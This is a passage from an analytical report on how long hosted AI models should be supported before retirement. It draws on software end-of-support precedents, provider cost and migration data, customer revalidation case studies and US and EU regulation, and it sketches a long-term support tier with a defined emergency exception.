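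### Adobe Flash: long notice and then a block

Adobe's Flash Player showed animations, games and video in web browsers. Criminals attacked it frequently, because almost every computer had it and any web page could give it a malicious file to open. On 25 July 2017 Adobe announced that it would stop updating and distributing Flash at the end of 2020. The same day, Apple, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla announced their own plans to phase it out.

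That was 41 months' notice, and the browser makers used the time to make Flash steadily less convenient. In 2019, for example, Google turned it off by default in Chrome, so users who still wanted it had to turn it back on. Adobe also built a block into the last versions of the player that stopped them from playing Flash content from 12 January 2021, even if the user did nothing. Chrome and Firefox dropped Flash the same month, and Microsoft released an update that removed the copy supplied with Windows.

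Even then, some organisations weren't ready. Staff at a railway depot in Dalian, China, lost a system they used to view train schedules and restored it by installing an older version of Flash that lacked the block. South Africa's tax authority released its own web browser so that people could still fill in its Flash forms. Adobe had allowed businesses to keep using Flash by listing particular sites where the player would continue to work or by buying further support from Harman.

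Flash is the closest software precedent for forcing users off a product because of a known hazard. Adobe's notice period was long enough for nearly everyone to prepare, and the block then forced the rest to stop using Flash. But Adobe could reasonably wait 41 months only because it kept fixing Flash until December 2020. Without those fixes, the same notice period would have left users exposed for more than three years.

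### Windows XP: a fix after the end

Microsoft released Windows XP in October 2001 and supported it until 8 April 2014. Customers had known the date for years, yet the analytics firm Net Applications estimated that more than a quarter of desktop computers were still running XP just before support ended. Some large users paid for longer support, including the British government, which spent about £5.5 million on another year of fixes for public bodies.

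On 12 May 2017 the WannaCry worm began spreading between Windows computers, encrypting files and demanding a ransom. Microsoft had fixed the flaw it exploited in March for supported versions of Windows. Microsoft also had a fix for Windows XP, but had given it only to customers with paid custom support. Within about a day of the outbreak it released the XP fix to everyone, three years after support had ended. Microsoft made another exception in May 2019 for BlueKeep, a flaw that could have allowed a similar worm.

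An infected XP computer could attack other people's machines, so its owner's decision to keep using an unsupported product put strangers at risk. That is a good reason for a supplier to release a fix after support ends, though each such fix makes the next deadline less believable. Microsoft could only offer the fix, since it couldn't turn XP off or make anyone install an update. The security company Kaspersky later found that nearly all the computers infected by WannaCry were running Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported and had already fixed. Many victims therefore hadn't installed a free update that was available to them.

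### Moving the users who stay behind

Suppliers often let customers stay on an old version for a rising price. According to TechSpot, organisations pay $61 per device for the first year of extended security updates for Windows 10, $122 for the second and $244 for the third. A customer who joins late also has to pay for the earlier years, according to ITPro's *New Windows 10 prices show Microsoft is getting desperate*. Coverage through the third year therefore costs $427 per device, regardless of when the organisation signs up.

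Consumers could buy only one year of extended security updates for Windows 10, for $30, and Microsoft later offered ways to get it for free. The programme was due to end on 13 October 2026. According to Microsoft's *Windows 10 Consumer Extended Security Updates (ESU)*, it covers only critical and important security fixes, with no new features or technical support.

Canonical sells support extensions that help customers keep their existing systems. It argues that keeping a system for more than a decade can be more sensible than a full upgrade in industries that are regulated or depend on particular hardware. It has raised the maximum support customers can buy from 12 years to 15. The nearest equivalent for AI models is the second half of Amazon Bedrock's notice period, when the developer may raise the price, but that lasts only three months.

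GitHub used brownouts, which are short planned outages, before closing its model service, but the technique is older. GitHub scheduled several in March and April 2025 before it stopped offering machines with Ubuntu 20.04 for customers' automated tests. Tests configured to use Ubuntu 20.04 failed for some hours on set days. Canonical was still providing standard support for that version and will sell fixes for it until 2035, but customers couldn't benefit from those extra years on GitHub's machines.

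A host can also close an old version to new users while letting existing users keep using it. Amazon does this with Lambda, a service that runs customers' short programs. Some time after a runtime's support ends, customers can no longer create new programs on it, and later they can't change their existing ones, though these can keep running indefinitely. Amazon also closes old models on Bedrock to new customers, but it then switches them off for everyone.

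Governments can order users to remove a product. On 5 February 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publicised a binding directive on "edge devices", the firewalls, routers and similar equipment that connect an organisation's network to the internet. According to CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), a device becomes unsupported when its manufacturer no longer monitors it for defects or supplies fixes. State-backed hackers use such devices to get into the rest of the network.

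Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices* lists the directive's deadlines for US federal civilian agencies. Agencies had to update whatever they could immediately, unless the update would break a critical function. Within three months they had to find every device on CISA's list of unsupported equipment. They have a year to remove devices whose support had already ended, and 18 months to remove the others they identify. The full timetable runs for 24 months.

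CISA allows a year or more for dealing with equipment that is likely to become dangerous, but only days when attackers are already exploiting a particular flaw. In September 2025 it issued an emergency directive about Cisco firewalls, ordering agencies to look for signs of a break-in and to disconnect, within five days, devices whose support had ended or would end that month. None of the main AI providers' lifecycle policies distinguishes between likely dangers and active attacks.

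Both directives bind the agencies that use the equipment, not its manufacturers, and CISA can only encourage private companies to follow the same advice. Neither directive covers AI models. A government could use the same kind of order to make its own departments stop using a hazardous model, even one they had downloaded, but the order wouldn't affect anyone else's access.

### Laws on support periods

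The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) will set a legal minimum support period for "products with digital elements", which include most connected devices and much commercial software. Its main obligations take effect on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must then deal with security vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected period of use if that is shorter, according to the text reproduced on the legal site SpringLex. The European Commission can set a minimum for a particular type of product if evidence suggests that manufacturers support it too briefly.

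Buyers must be able to see the month and year in which support ends. Security fixes must be free, and manufacturers should send them separately from new features where they can. The reason, according to the guide *Provide security updates throughout the support period*, is that customers can then install a fix without worrying about what else will change. A fix must also stay available for at least ten years after its release, as Sorena AI (2026) explains in its guide to the Act.

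Even so, the Act doesn't guarantee LTS for a particular version. A manufacturer can provide the five years of security the Act guarantees through a series of upgrades, and may stop fixing an older version if users can move to the latest one for free and without extra spending on the hardware or software around it. The rule doesn't protect customers who need the old version's exact behaviour.

The Act probably wouldn't keep any particular AI model in service. It generally doesn't cover an online service that customers reach only through an API. But when a company sells a device or an app that depends on its own remote servers, the Act treats that remote processing as part of the product, so a chatbot app and the model behind it may be covered. Even then, the company would have to keep the product secure, which it could do by replacing the model. The Act is also about cybersecurity, so a model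 that flatters people into harmful decisions would probably not count as having a vulnerability.

It is less clear how the Act applies to downloadable models. It might cover a company that sells one as a software product, but it exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. Many open-weight models are hard to place in either category because of their licences and the way their developers make money.

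The United Kingdom has a simpler rule, in force since 29 April 2024 under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022. Manufacturers of consumer devices that can connect to the internet or a network must publish the minimum period for which they will provide security updates, with an end date. The law doesn't set a length for that period, so a manufacturer could offer a very short one if it said so. The rule applies to physical products such as phones and smart speakers, so it doesn't cover an AI model offered on its own. It also doesn't prevent a smart speaker's manufacturer from changing the AI model the speaker uses to answer questions.

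### End dates that software can read

Published end-of-support dates help only if the people responsible for the software see them. An organisation may depend on thousands of pieces of software, each with its end date on a different web page, so several groups have been designing formats that let programs check the dates.

OpenEoX, from the standards body OASIS, is the most ambitious format for recording support dates. Cisco, Dell, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle and Red Hat were among the companies that supported its white paper (OASIS, 2025). The format records four dates: when the product first went on general sale, when sales end, when security fixes end and when all support ends. *Bridging the Gap in Product Lifecycle Management* (Harband and Roguski, 2026) explains that it can also describe different levels of support and regional differences. That flexibility would suit a model such as Claude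 Sonnet 4.5, which has different end dates on different platforms.

OpenEoX is also the only one of these formats whose designers have proposed using it for AI. They say the same fields could apply to AI models, according to SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Propose Standard For End-of-Life Security Disclosures*. But the committee's official scope is commercial and open-source software and hardware, and it doesn't specifically mention models. The standard isn't finished. In *Motion for #176*, committee member Stefan Hagen (2026) proposed in April 2026 that a release candidate of the core specification be submitted for publication.

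The four dates would need some interpretation. For a hosted model, the end of all support would presumably be the retirement date. An open-weight model has no such date, because people can run their copies for as long as they like. A date for the end of security fixes is meaningful only if the supplier was providing them, and the model policies include no commitment to do so.

A smaller format, Ecma International's *Common Lifecycle Enumeration (CLE) specification* (2025), records individual events, such as a version reaching end of life or a project changing its name. Harband and Roguski describe it as a quick option for maintainers of a single open-source project. A program can use CLE records to identify two names that refer to the same component. Users of model aliases have the opposite problem, because one alias can refer to two different models in the same year.

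Web services can warn developers more directly, through headers, the short lines of information that come before the main content of each reply to a program's request. *The Sunset HTTP Header Field* (Wilde, 2019) defines a header that gives the date on which a web address is likely to stop responding. *The Deprecation HTTP Response Header Field* (Dalal and Wilde, 2025) adds one for the date of deprecation, which can come with a link to further details. A provider could put both in every reply from a deprecated model. The warning would then reach every program still using the model, even if the email announcing its retirement went to someone who no longer works on the program.

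These headers apply to web addresses, which makes them awkward for some AI services. Google's Gemini API and Amazon Bedrock put the model's name in the address, so a Sunset header there could refer to one model. OpenAI and Anthropic use the same address for many models and put the name inside the request, so a Sunset header on a reply would, read strictly, mean that the whole service is ending. Both companies could instead attach the header to the separate address they provide for information about each model, but a program would receive it there only if its developer had written it to check that address.

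## The case for short lifecycles set by the provider

Unlike an old operating system, an old hosted model occupies its provider's chips for as long as it stays in service, and providers say they can't keep every model running. Defenders of short lifecycles add that most customers have switched to another model by the time one retires, and that every old model is another system to keep safe.

### The cost of serving many models

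Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) calls retirement "currently necessary" because the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in line with the number served. In early December 2026, Anthropic was serving 18 models and had retired 20. At that rate of growth, serving all 38 would cost about twice as much, though this estimate is probably too high because few people would still be using the earliest models. Anthropic released at least 15 of the 18 in 2026. If it kept up that pace and supported every model for five years, as Canonical does with each LTS release of Ubuntu, it would be serving at least 75 models at once.

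Much of the cost comes from idle hardware. Most models run on GPUs, chips that work efficiently when they process many requests together. But a GPU can only combine requests for the same model, so GPUs set aside for a rarely used model do very little. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the waste at Alibaba Cloud, which was serving 779 models on about 30,000 GPUs. The least popular 94% of models received 1.35% of requests but occupied 17.7% of the GPUs, more than 5,000. Many were probably niche models rather than old ones, but a model near retirement has the same problem.

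Engineers can reduce this waste by having models share GPUs, so that the number of GPUs needed depends on how many models are busy at once rather than on how many there are. Xiang and colleagues give the expected number of busy models as M(1 − e^(−λT)), where M is the number of models, λ is the number of requests each model gets per second and T is the number of seconds a request takes. In their example, each model gets a request about every 27 seconds and takes 17 seconds to answer it, so nearly half the models are busy at any time and sharing saves little. If each model got one request every ten minutes, fewer than 3% would be busy at once. Old models that hardly anyone uses should therefore be the cheapest to keep on shared hardware.

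Alibaba's system goes further and can switch models partway through an answer. It cut the GPUs needed for several dozen models from 1,192 to 213. The largest of these had 72 billion parameters, and bigger models are harder to swap in and out. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ModelLess*, describe a system at the Chinese company Ant Group that moves the weights of idle models from the GPUs to the server's ordinary memory. GLM-5.2, a model spread across eight GPUs, was ready to run again in about four seconds, compared with more than four minutes for a start from scratch. Using a week of records from 1,100 GPUs that served rarely used models, they estimated that other work could use 38% of the GPU time, though they call this an idealised upper limit.

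So the link between the number of models and the cost isn't fixed, and Anthropic's word "currently" allows for that. Anthropic has also made an exception to its own rule. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* repeats the cost argument but announces that the retired model will stay available to paying users of the Claude app and, on request, through the API. Anthropic can evidently afford this for one model, but it hasn't promised to do the same for others.

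Sharing GPUs doesn't reduce the complexity, which may be the larger part of the cost. *On Deprecations* (Tessera and Janus, 2025), an essay from the research group Anima Labs, argues against retiring models. Tessera and Janus say computing capacity is easy to adjust to demand and most of the expense is in maintaining software. If they are right, that helps the providers' case more than they allow, because engineers have to keep each old model working as everything around it changes. For example, recent Claude models reject most values of "temperature", a setting that controls how varied the answers are, but older ones accept them on earlier versions of the API. As long as Anthropic serves both, it has to maintain and document both behaviours.

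Capacity is a weaker reason for retiring a model that people still use heavily, because its replacement then needs chips to serve their requests. Tessera and Janus point out that the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still beating several newer models on one marketplace when Anthropic retired it, and they conclude that the retirement saved nothing. That goes a little too far, because one large pool of chips handles sudden peaks in demand better than two small ones, and a newer model may earn more per chip. Still, their proposal to retire a model only when its traffic falls below a sustainable level fits the capacity argument better than retirement at a set age does, though customers would find it harder to predict the date.

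### How quickly customers leave

OpenAI removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT in February 2026 to concentrate on the GPT-5.2 models that most people were using, according to Neowin's *OpenAI to retire legacy GPT AI models on ChatGPT despite expecting backlash*. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) has the best evidence on how quickly customers switch models. It studies OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from nearly every major developer and lets customers switch by changing one name in their code.

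Zhang and colleagues assembled weekly data on 358 model versions from February 2024 to October 2026. They used each version's list price and the number of tokens it processed to estimate its share of the revenue of all paid versions. They measured the decline from a version's fourth week on the marketplace, to allow for the launch period. A frontier version, defined as one in the top tenth for capability at launch, typically lost half its revenue share in the next twelve weeks and about 96% after a year.

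Newer models from rival developers took about four fifths of the lost share. A developer's own new model can also draw users away from an old one quickly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than 80% of paid revenue on OpenRouter in early 2025 and lost three quarters of that within four weeks of its successor's release. Anthropic retired it eight months later.

Most customers on OpenRouter had left a model long before its developer retired it. Developers typically announced a retirement eleven months after release, when the version's share had fallen to 2.5% of its peak and it had already earned 88% of its lifetime revenue on OpenRouter. They stopped serving it after sixteen months.

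However, a model's share can fall without its revenue falling, because the market is growing. A model that earns $10 in a $100 market has a 10% share, but if it still earns $10 when the market reaches $1,200, its share is 0.8%. OpenRouter's paid revenue grew about that fast. Among the 28 frontier versions still on sale after a year, the typical version had lost 91% of its share but only 8% of its revenue. But OpenRouter has grown faster than the largest developers, and at their growth rates the fall in revenue would be between 67% and 78%. The group also excludes versions that developers had already withdrawn, which lost users faster.

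The 96% figure therefore overstates the burden of old models. If a model's revenue and price hold steady, it handles about as much work as it did a year earlier and takes up a smaller share of a growing stock of chips.

The overall average also hides large differences between uses. Zhang and colleagues measured how quickly frontier versions lost their share of tokens in each of OpenRouter's twelve request categories.

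| Use | Share of classified tokens | Time to lose half its share |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 51% | 9 weeks |
| Technology | 22% | 14 weeks |
| Finance | 2.5% | 19 weeks |
| Legal | 0.9% | 22 weeks |
| Role-play | 10% | 29 weeks |
| Health | 0.8% | 38 weeks |
| Translation | 0.9% | No measurable decline |

Programmers have good reason to move to a more capable model, because it makes fewer mistakes and a coding agent fails when its model makes one. Someone whose translations are already good enough may gain nothing from a new model and still has to test it. The translation result may be partly misleading, because new users kept adopting each version for most of its first year, which would hide the fact that others were leaving. Even so, some customers seem to have no commercial reason to leave a model when its provider retires it. They may be a large share of users even though they use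 a small share of tokens, because a single coding agent can use more tokens than thousands of people chatting.

The data exclude large enterprises with negotiated contracts and developers' own apps, such as ChatGPT. Zhang and colleagues expect businesses that have formally tested a model in their systems to switch more slowly. Their figures describe the customers who find it easiest to switch and who least need a guaranteed support period.

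### Keeping old models safe

The safety argument for short lifecycles is that they leave the provider with fewer models to protect against new attacks. People keep discovering these attacks, so even a model that was perfectly safe at release needs continued attention. When someone publishes a new jailbreak, the provider has to find out which of its models are vulnerable, and a fix that works for one may fail on another or make it refuse harmless requests. With 18 models in service, Anthropic may have to run up to 18 checks for each new attack. It can save work by sharing safety classifiers between models, but it still has to check that they work properly with each one. This argument holds even if providers are wrong that newer models are safer.

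European rules add to the work. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI helps developers comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. Developers that sign it must assess and reduce such risks throughout a model's lifecycle, with ongoing monitoring, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A developer that keeps five of these models in service presumably has to do this for all five.

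There is little evidence of how much this work costs, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives a figure when explaining why it retires models. The argument is plausible, but it would be much stronger if a provider published, say, the number of staff hours it spends each year on safeguards for a model that few people use.

Tessera and Janus accept that attackers' methods improve but doubt that retiring old models prevents much harm. They argue that the most dangerous uses require the most capable models. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers backed by the Chinese state had used its programming agent, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations. Tessera and Janus believe that older models could not have carried out those attacks. They add that anyone who wants a model without safeguards can download one.

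This seems right about weapons and hacking, but it is less convincing about people who use a model in good faith. A sycophantic model can harm its users without being very capable, and those users probably weren't looking for a model without safeguards. Tessera and Janus also suggest limiting old models to researchers, with closer monitoring and caps on use. The provider would then have fewer users to monitor, but everyone else would still have to migrate.

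### Who decides and who pays

The provider alone controls when a commercial model expires, as Kim points out, but its customers have to do the work of switching to a new one. According to the trade site VKTR, companies have to retest their prompts and workflows and, if they trained the old model on their own data, repeat that training. Zhang and colleagues note that heavy users can recover the cost of switching within weeks, while light users may never recover it.

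A retirement could therefore cost customers more in total than it saves the provider. The provider doesn't pay those costs, so it has little direct reason to count them. Competition gives it some reason to be careful, because a customer who has to test a new model anyway may well test a rival's too.

Defenders of short lifecycles reply that customers who need a model for longer can pay for it, so the provider wouldn't have to keep every model in service for a few customers. OpenAI already offers dedicated capacity after shutdown in some cases. Amazon sells dedicated capacity on Bedrock to customers who pay in advance. Tessera and Janus ask why retired Claude models can't stay available on those terms, which they think would require little work from Anthropic.

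The data company Databricks limits the number of people who depend on an old model before it sets a retirement date. Under its *AI models maintenance policy*, a "legacy" model stays open only to customers who used it in the 30 days before it became "legacy". Customers can host open-weight models themselves, as Google Cloud suggests when it ends its managed service for one.

Paying for longer service suits a bank that can negotiate a contract, if the developer will sell one. A freelance translator who prefers an old model is unlikely to rent GPUs to keep it. Systems like Ant Group's might eventually make longer service affordable for smaller customers, because Ant charges only for the time a model holds GPUs, and a sleeping model holds none. The price would still have to cover the engineers who keep the old model working and safe.

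## The case for guaranteed support periods

Supporters of guaranteed support periods want the standard terms to promise longer service, with at least some models staying available and unchanged until a date the provider publishes at launch. They want stability more than access to any particular old model. In the OpenAI forum thread *Is GPT 4.1 Mini API getting retired?*, one developer asks for models that are "fast", "literal", "boring" and "predictable", for systems such as workflow engines that don't need a model to reason at length.

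### What a change of model breaks

Developers usually tune an application's prompts, the written instructions it sends to the model, to one model's behavior. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of Tursio, a search tool that turns questions about a company's data into database queries. On GPT-4-32k, Tursio's prompts passed every test. With the same prompts, GPT-4.1 passed 98% and GPT-4.5-preview 97.3%. Both newer models, for example, misread a column called TIMES_LATE as a measure of time. After the team rewrote the prompts, GPT-4.1 passed every test.

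Tursio handles thousands of queries a day. If 2% of them had failed, as in the tests, it would have produced dozens of bad results daily, and some would have looked normal. OpenAI had given a year's notice that it would retire GPT-4-32k, so Tursio moved to GPT-4.5-preview. OpenAI then announced the end of that model before GPT-4-32k had shut down. GPT-4.5-preview was a preview, however, and OpenAI now advises against relying on previews for critical work.

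Verint, whose software helps staff in customer-service centres, replaces the language models in more than a dozen products about once a year. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes the replacement of Claude 3 Haiku in one of them, a question-answering tool that handles 5.3 million chats a month. The team started with 11 candidate models and 451 test questions, and three people graded 146 answers by hand to check how reliable the automatic scoring was. The team dropped two candidates that couldn't reliably produce the format the product needs. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the most accurate answers, but it was available in only one of the four regions outside the United States that the team had to cover.

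Verint chose Qwen3-32B for most of the work. It was faster and cheaper than the old model, and about ten percentage points more accurate on the company's own questions. Defenders of short lifecycles could fairly cite this case, since a customer that didn't have to switch might have kept the worse model. But Verint had to migrate on a timetable it hadn't set, and it still had the other products to move.

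The work also grows with the number of prompts. One question to a business application may pass through a safety check, a step that identifies what the user wants, a rewriting step, an answering step and a formatting step. *AI Assurance* (2026) recommends retesting each step when the model changes. Kim notes that a good average score can hide questions that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong.

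Providers can make testing harder by retiring their tools around the same time as their models. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company scheduled Evals, its testing platform, to close on 30 November 2026, 11 days before GPT-5's shutdown. It made existing tests read-only a month before the platform's closure. Customers who relied on Evals and had not moved to another tool could therefore no longer edit their tests in the last six weeks of GPT-5's notice period.

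### Medical devices and banks

Most software companies decide for themselves how much testing is enough, but medical device makers have to satisfy a regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, a product with a language model in it, according to the consultancy Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). UpDoc's model handles the conversation, while a fixed protocol governs the medical part and presumably also limits what a change of model can break.

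In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which it describes in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished device rather than rely on tests of the underlying model alone. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), after a change of model the manufacturer could repeat the tests that the device passed before going on sale. These might cover how the device recognises emergencies, calculates doses and copes with different accents. The manufacturer might originally have confirmed the results through "shadow deployment", in which the device runs during normal care but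 nobody acts on its output.

The FDA hasn't decided how closely to regulate such changes. The options range from a note in the manufacturer's quality records to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Authorisation alone could take longer than a 60-day notice period. For a 510(k), the usual route to market for moderate-risk devices, the FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time waiting for the manufacturer's answers. The manufacturer must also finish its tests before applying.

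A predetermined change control plan can avoid the need for a new application, because the FDA authorises certain future changes in advance. The FDA's guidance on these plans includes six worked scenarios, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. But a plan has to describe the change, and Hall Render points out that updates to generative AI are hard to specify beforehand. This is even harder when the provider hasn't named the replacement. The FDA has also suggested a voluntary file in which model developers could confidentially record, among other things, their commitments to give notice of updates.

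None of this binds anyone yet, and Covington warns that formal policy could be months or years away. Meanwhile, Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate fixed versions and notice of changes with their model suppliers. Hospitals that use these tools need to do their own testing, because a device that worked elsewhere may not suit their patients or records.

US banks face softer expectations. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other regulators, recommends that banks validate models, including those bought from vendors, generally before first use. The guidance isn't enforceable and excludes generative AI, though the regulators plan to ask for information about generative AI models, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance*. So an American bank that retests its chatbot after every model change is probably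 following its own policy or a broader legal duty, not a specific rule about language models.

Companies have published much more about what revalidation involves than about how many weeks it takes. Casey and colleagues call their migration windows short, and Reflexivity, a company that builds on these models, asks for windows longer than 60 days in its blog post *Deep Research*. Neither complaint proves that 60 days is unworkable. Sixty days may be enough for a tool like Tursio's, but it clearly isn't enough for a device that needs a new 510(k).

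### What European law requires

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) sets new European Union liability rules for products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. People harmed by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Software counts as a product even when customers use it through the cloud, and under the directive's explanatory recitals, developers of AI systems count as manufacturers. The directive therefore probably covers products built on hosted models, and perhaps the models themselves.

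A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. That defence fails if the product lacked an update "necessary to maintain safety" and the manufacturer was able to supply one. The recitals discuss this rule in terms of security flaws, but the article's wording is broader. It might cover an update that would have stopped a chatbot from encouraging self-harm, especially as the directive counts medically recognised psychological harm as injury.

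This makes it expensive to leave a hazard unrepaired, but it doesn't oblige anyone to keep supporting a product. The recitals rule out any duty under the directive to provide updates. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act imposes that duty, but only for security updates, as its *Recital 31* makes clear. A provider can limit its liability by retiring a model before it harms more people, so the directive may even encourage providers to retire models sooner. It also doesn't help a business whose software fails on the retirement date, because only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damaged property or lost data, with exceptions for property and data used for work.

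The directive gives device makers a reason to want a fixed model. A person injured by a faulty component can claim against the makers of both the component and the finished product. A device maker that consents to automatic model upgrades may therefore have to pay for a fault introduced by one of them. Long support doesn't create liability by itself, because a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists.

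The EU's financial rules come closer to requiring an overlap between old and new services. *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), known as DORA, applies to banks, insurers and other financial firms. *Article 28 General principles* (2022) requires these firms to have a documented and tested exit plan for any outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. They must also identify alternatives, so that they can leave the supplier without disrupting their business. The recitals favour contracts with mandatory transition periods, during which the supplier keeps providing the service. A bank that screens payments with a language model could cite DORA when asking its supplier to keep the old model running alongside the new one.

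These duties fall on the bank, though, and the article is about leaving a supplier altogether. It doesn't clearly cover a supplier that replaces one model with another. A longer notice clause alone also wouldn't make the bank compliant. In FinTech Global's *DORA compliance*, the company Copla argues that a service can be legal to terminate and still "operationally immovable". A bank that has never tested its fallback is in that position however much notice it gets.

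### What a long-term support tier would contain

In *Offer separate short-term and long-term support LLM endpoints*, a customer of the cloud company Nebius proposes bringing the long-term support label to hosted models, with each model marked as short-term or long-term. Nebius could replace a short-term model without notice whenever a better version came out, but would keep a long-term model available even after it became outdated. This is a sensible trade because the provider can replace most of its models freely in return for a firm promise about a few.

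The fuller version below is an illustration. Providers, customers and regulators have proposed or adopted parts of it, but the two-year and six-month figures are only examples.

| Part | What the provider would promise | Closest proposal or practice |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen snapshot | The same weights and default settings throughout | Anthropic and OpenAI sell fixed snapshots; the Nebius customer wants a long-term option |
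| End date at launch | A fixed date two years after release | Microsoft sets a fixed date, nominally after 18 months |
| Limited updates | Changes only to the safeguards around the model, with notice of each one | The FDA has raised notice of updates; the limit is an illustration |
| Overlap | A supported successor at least six months before the end date | DORA favours transition periods; the length is an illustration |
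| Hazard exception | Early withdrawal only for severe hazards that the terms define | OpenAI and Microsoft reserve a right to retire models early; the definition is an illustration |

Customers would still need to test updates that change only the safeguards. A stricter safety classifier could, for example, block a pharmacist's legitimate questions about overdoses even though the model's weights hadn't changed. Customers would need to know when each update was coming and, except in an emergency, have a few days to try it. Even the ordinary software around models is only beginning to get this kind of support. LiteLLM, whose gateway software passes requests to many models, planned a one-month pilot of a long-term support version from November 2026, according to *Release cadence changes and an LTS version pilot*.

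The cost would depend on how many models qualified. If a provider launched one long-term model every 18 months and supported each for two years, successive models would overlap for six months and no more than two would ever be in service at once. That largely answers the capacity argument, though engineers would still have to maintain the older model.

The promise would also have to state which platforms it covered. A guarantee from OpenAI alone wouldn't have helped Copilot users in May 2026, when GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of GPT-4.1* (2026) gave them 25 days' notice that GitHub was dropping the model, five months before OpenAI announced its retirement.

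### One application over twelve months

Suppose that on 1 January 2027 a hospital starts using a tool that drafts discharge letters. The tool has five prompts and runs on a model released on 1 May 2026. The first column of the table follows Anthropic's minimum terms, which are a year of service and 60 days' notice.

Under those terms, the provider announces the retirement on 2 March and retires the model on 1 May. The hospital moves to a replacement released on 1 February, and on 3 December it learns that this model will be retired on 1 February 2028. Under two-year support, the original model remains available until 1 May 2028, and its successor becomes available on 1 November 2027. In both cases the provider updates its safety classifiers four times a year.

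| During 2027 | 60-day notice | Two-year support |
|---|---|---|
| Forced changes of model | 1 | 0 |
| Full rounds of tests the hospital has to start | 2 | 0 |
| Prompts to retest in those rounds | 10 | 0 |
| Short checks after safeguard updates | 4, perhaps without warning | 4, with warning |
| Time to test the next model | 60 days | 6 months, from 1 November |
| End date known on 1 January | No, only the earliest possible date | Yes |

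If both patterns continued, the hospital would change models every nine months under the 60-day terms and every 18 months under two-year support. That probably exaggerates the difference, because many models outlast their minimum and Verint has changed models about once a year.

A customer that adopts a model late in its support period benefits less from the guarantee. Even with two-year support, a hospital that adopted the original model in March 2028 would have to stop using it two months later. But it would have known this when it adopted the model and could have chosen the successor instead. Changing models less often also has drawbacks, since a customer may go longer without improvements like the one Verint got, and the eventual change may be larger.

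### Would guaranteed support keep a hazardous model in use?

A provider that had promised two years of support couldn't retire a model as freely as Anthropic or OpenAI can now, so critics can reasonably worry that people would be exposed to a hazardous model for longer.

An emergency exception solves the problem for the worst hazards, because the provider could act as quickly as it can now. Few providers would cut a model's life short over trivial hazards anyway. The difficult cases are the hazards in between, which might make a provider want to withdraw the model within months but wouldn't qualify as emergencies. A mildly sycophantic model, for example, may do a little harm to a great many people without causing any single incident that looks urgent, and changing the safeguards around it may not help much.

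Such a model could do real damage in a companionship app over its remaining 20 months of support, but the same flaw might hardly matter in a tool that drafts discharge letters for a doctor to check. A provider could therefore close the model to new customers and risky uses while keeping its promise to the hospital. This would reduce exposure to the flaw without eliminating it, and supporters of guaranteed periods should accept the remaining exposure as a drawback of their proposal.

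Making the exception very broad would avoid that cost but destroy the guarantee. Under its undefined exception for safety or compliance, OpenAI promises only as much notice as is reasonably possible. A provider with an exception that loose could cite a jailbreak whenever it wanted its chips back. To be usable, an exception would have to settle at least the following points, and the answers here are illustrations:

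- **Severity.** Serious injury, substantial help with weapons of mass casualty or damaging attacks on other people's computers would qualify. The mere existence of a jailbreak wouldn't.
- **Evidence.** Either the harm has already happened, or someone other than the person who reported the hazard has reproduced it.
- **Repair.** The provider first tries to update the safeguards or block the dangerous use, unless people are in immediate danger.
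- **Speed.** The provider may withdraw the model within a day if harm is under way, but gives 30 days if the danger is serious and nobody has yet exploited it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA makes a similar distinction for network equipment.
- **Decision.** A named person at the provider decides and gives customers the reason in writing, and someone independent reviews the decision afterwards.
- **Customers.** They get a refund for the unused period, a suggested fallback and an explanation of what would allow the model to return.

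The refund should be large enough to discourage a provider from using the exception to withdraw unprofitable models, but not so large that the provider might delay admitting that a hazard is severe. The new liability rules in Directive (EU) 2024/2853 give providers another reason to delay, because courts must take a safety recall into account when they decide whether a product was defective, although a recall isn't proof by itself. A provider might therefore prefer to present a withdrawal as a routine retirement, which is another reason to require a written explanation.

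Even a well-drafted exception could leave a hospital without its model overnight. The safest precaution would be to test a second model in advance, much as DORA requires banks to plan for losing a critical supplier. Federal Reserve guidance for older kinds of model lets a bank with an urgent need start using a model before it has finished validating it, provided that the bank considers limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. A hospital without a tested backup could similarly use an untested replacement to draft letters for a few weeks, with a doctor checking each one against the patient's notes.

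## The case for keeping old models available

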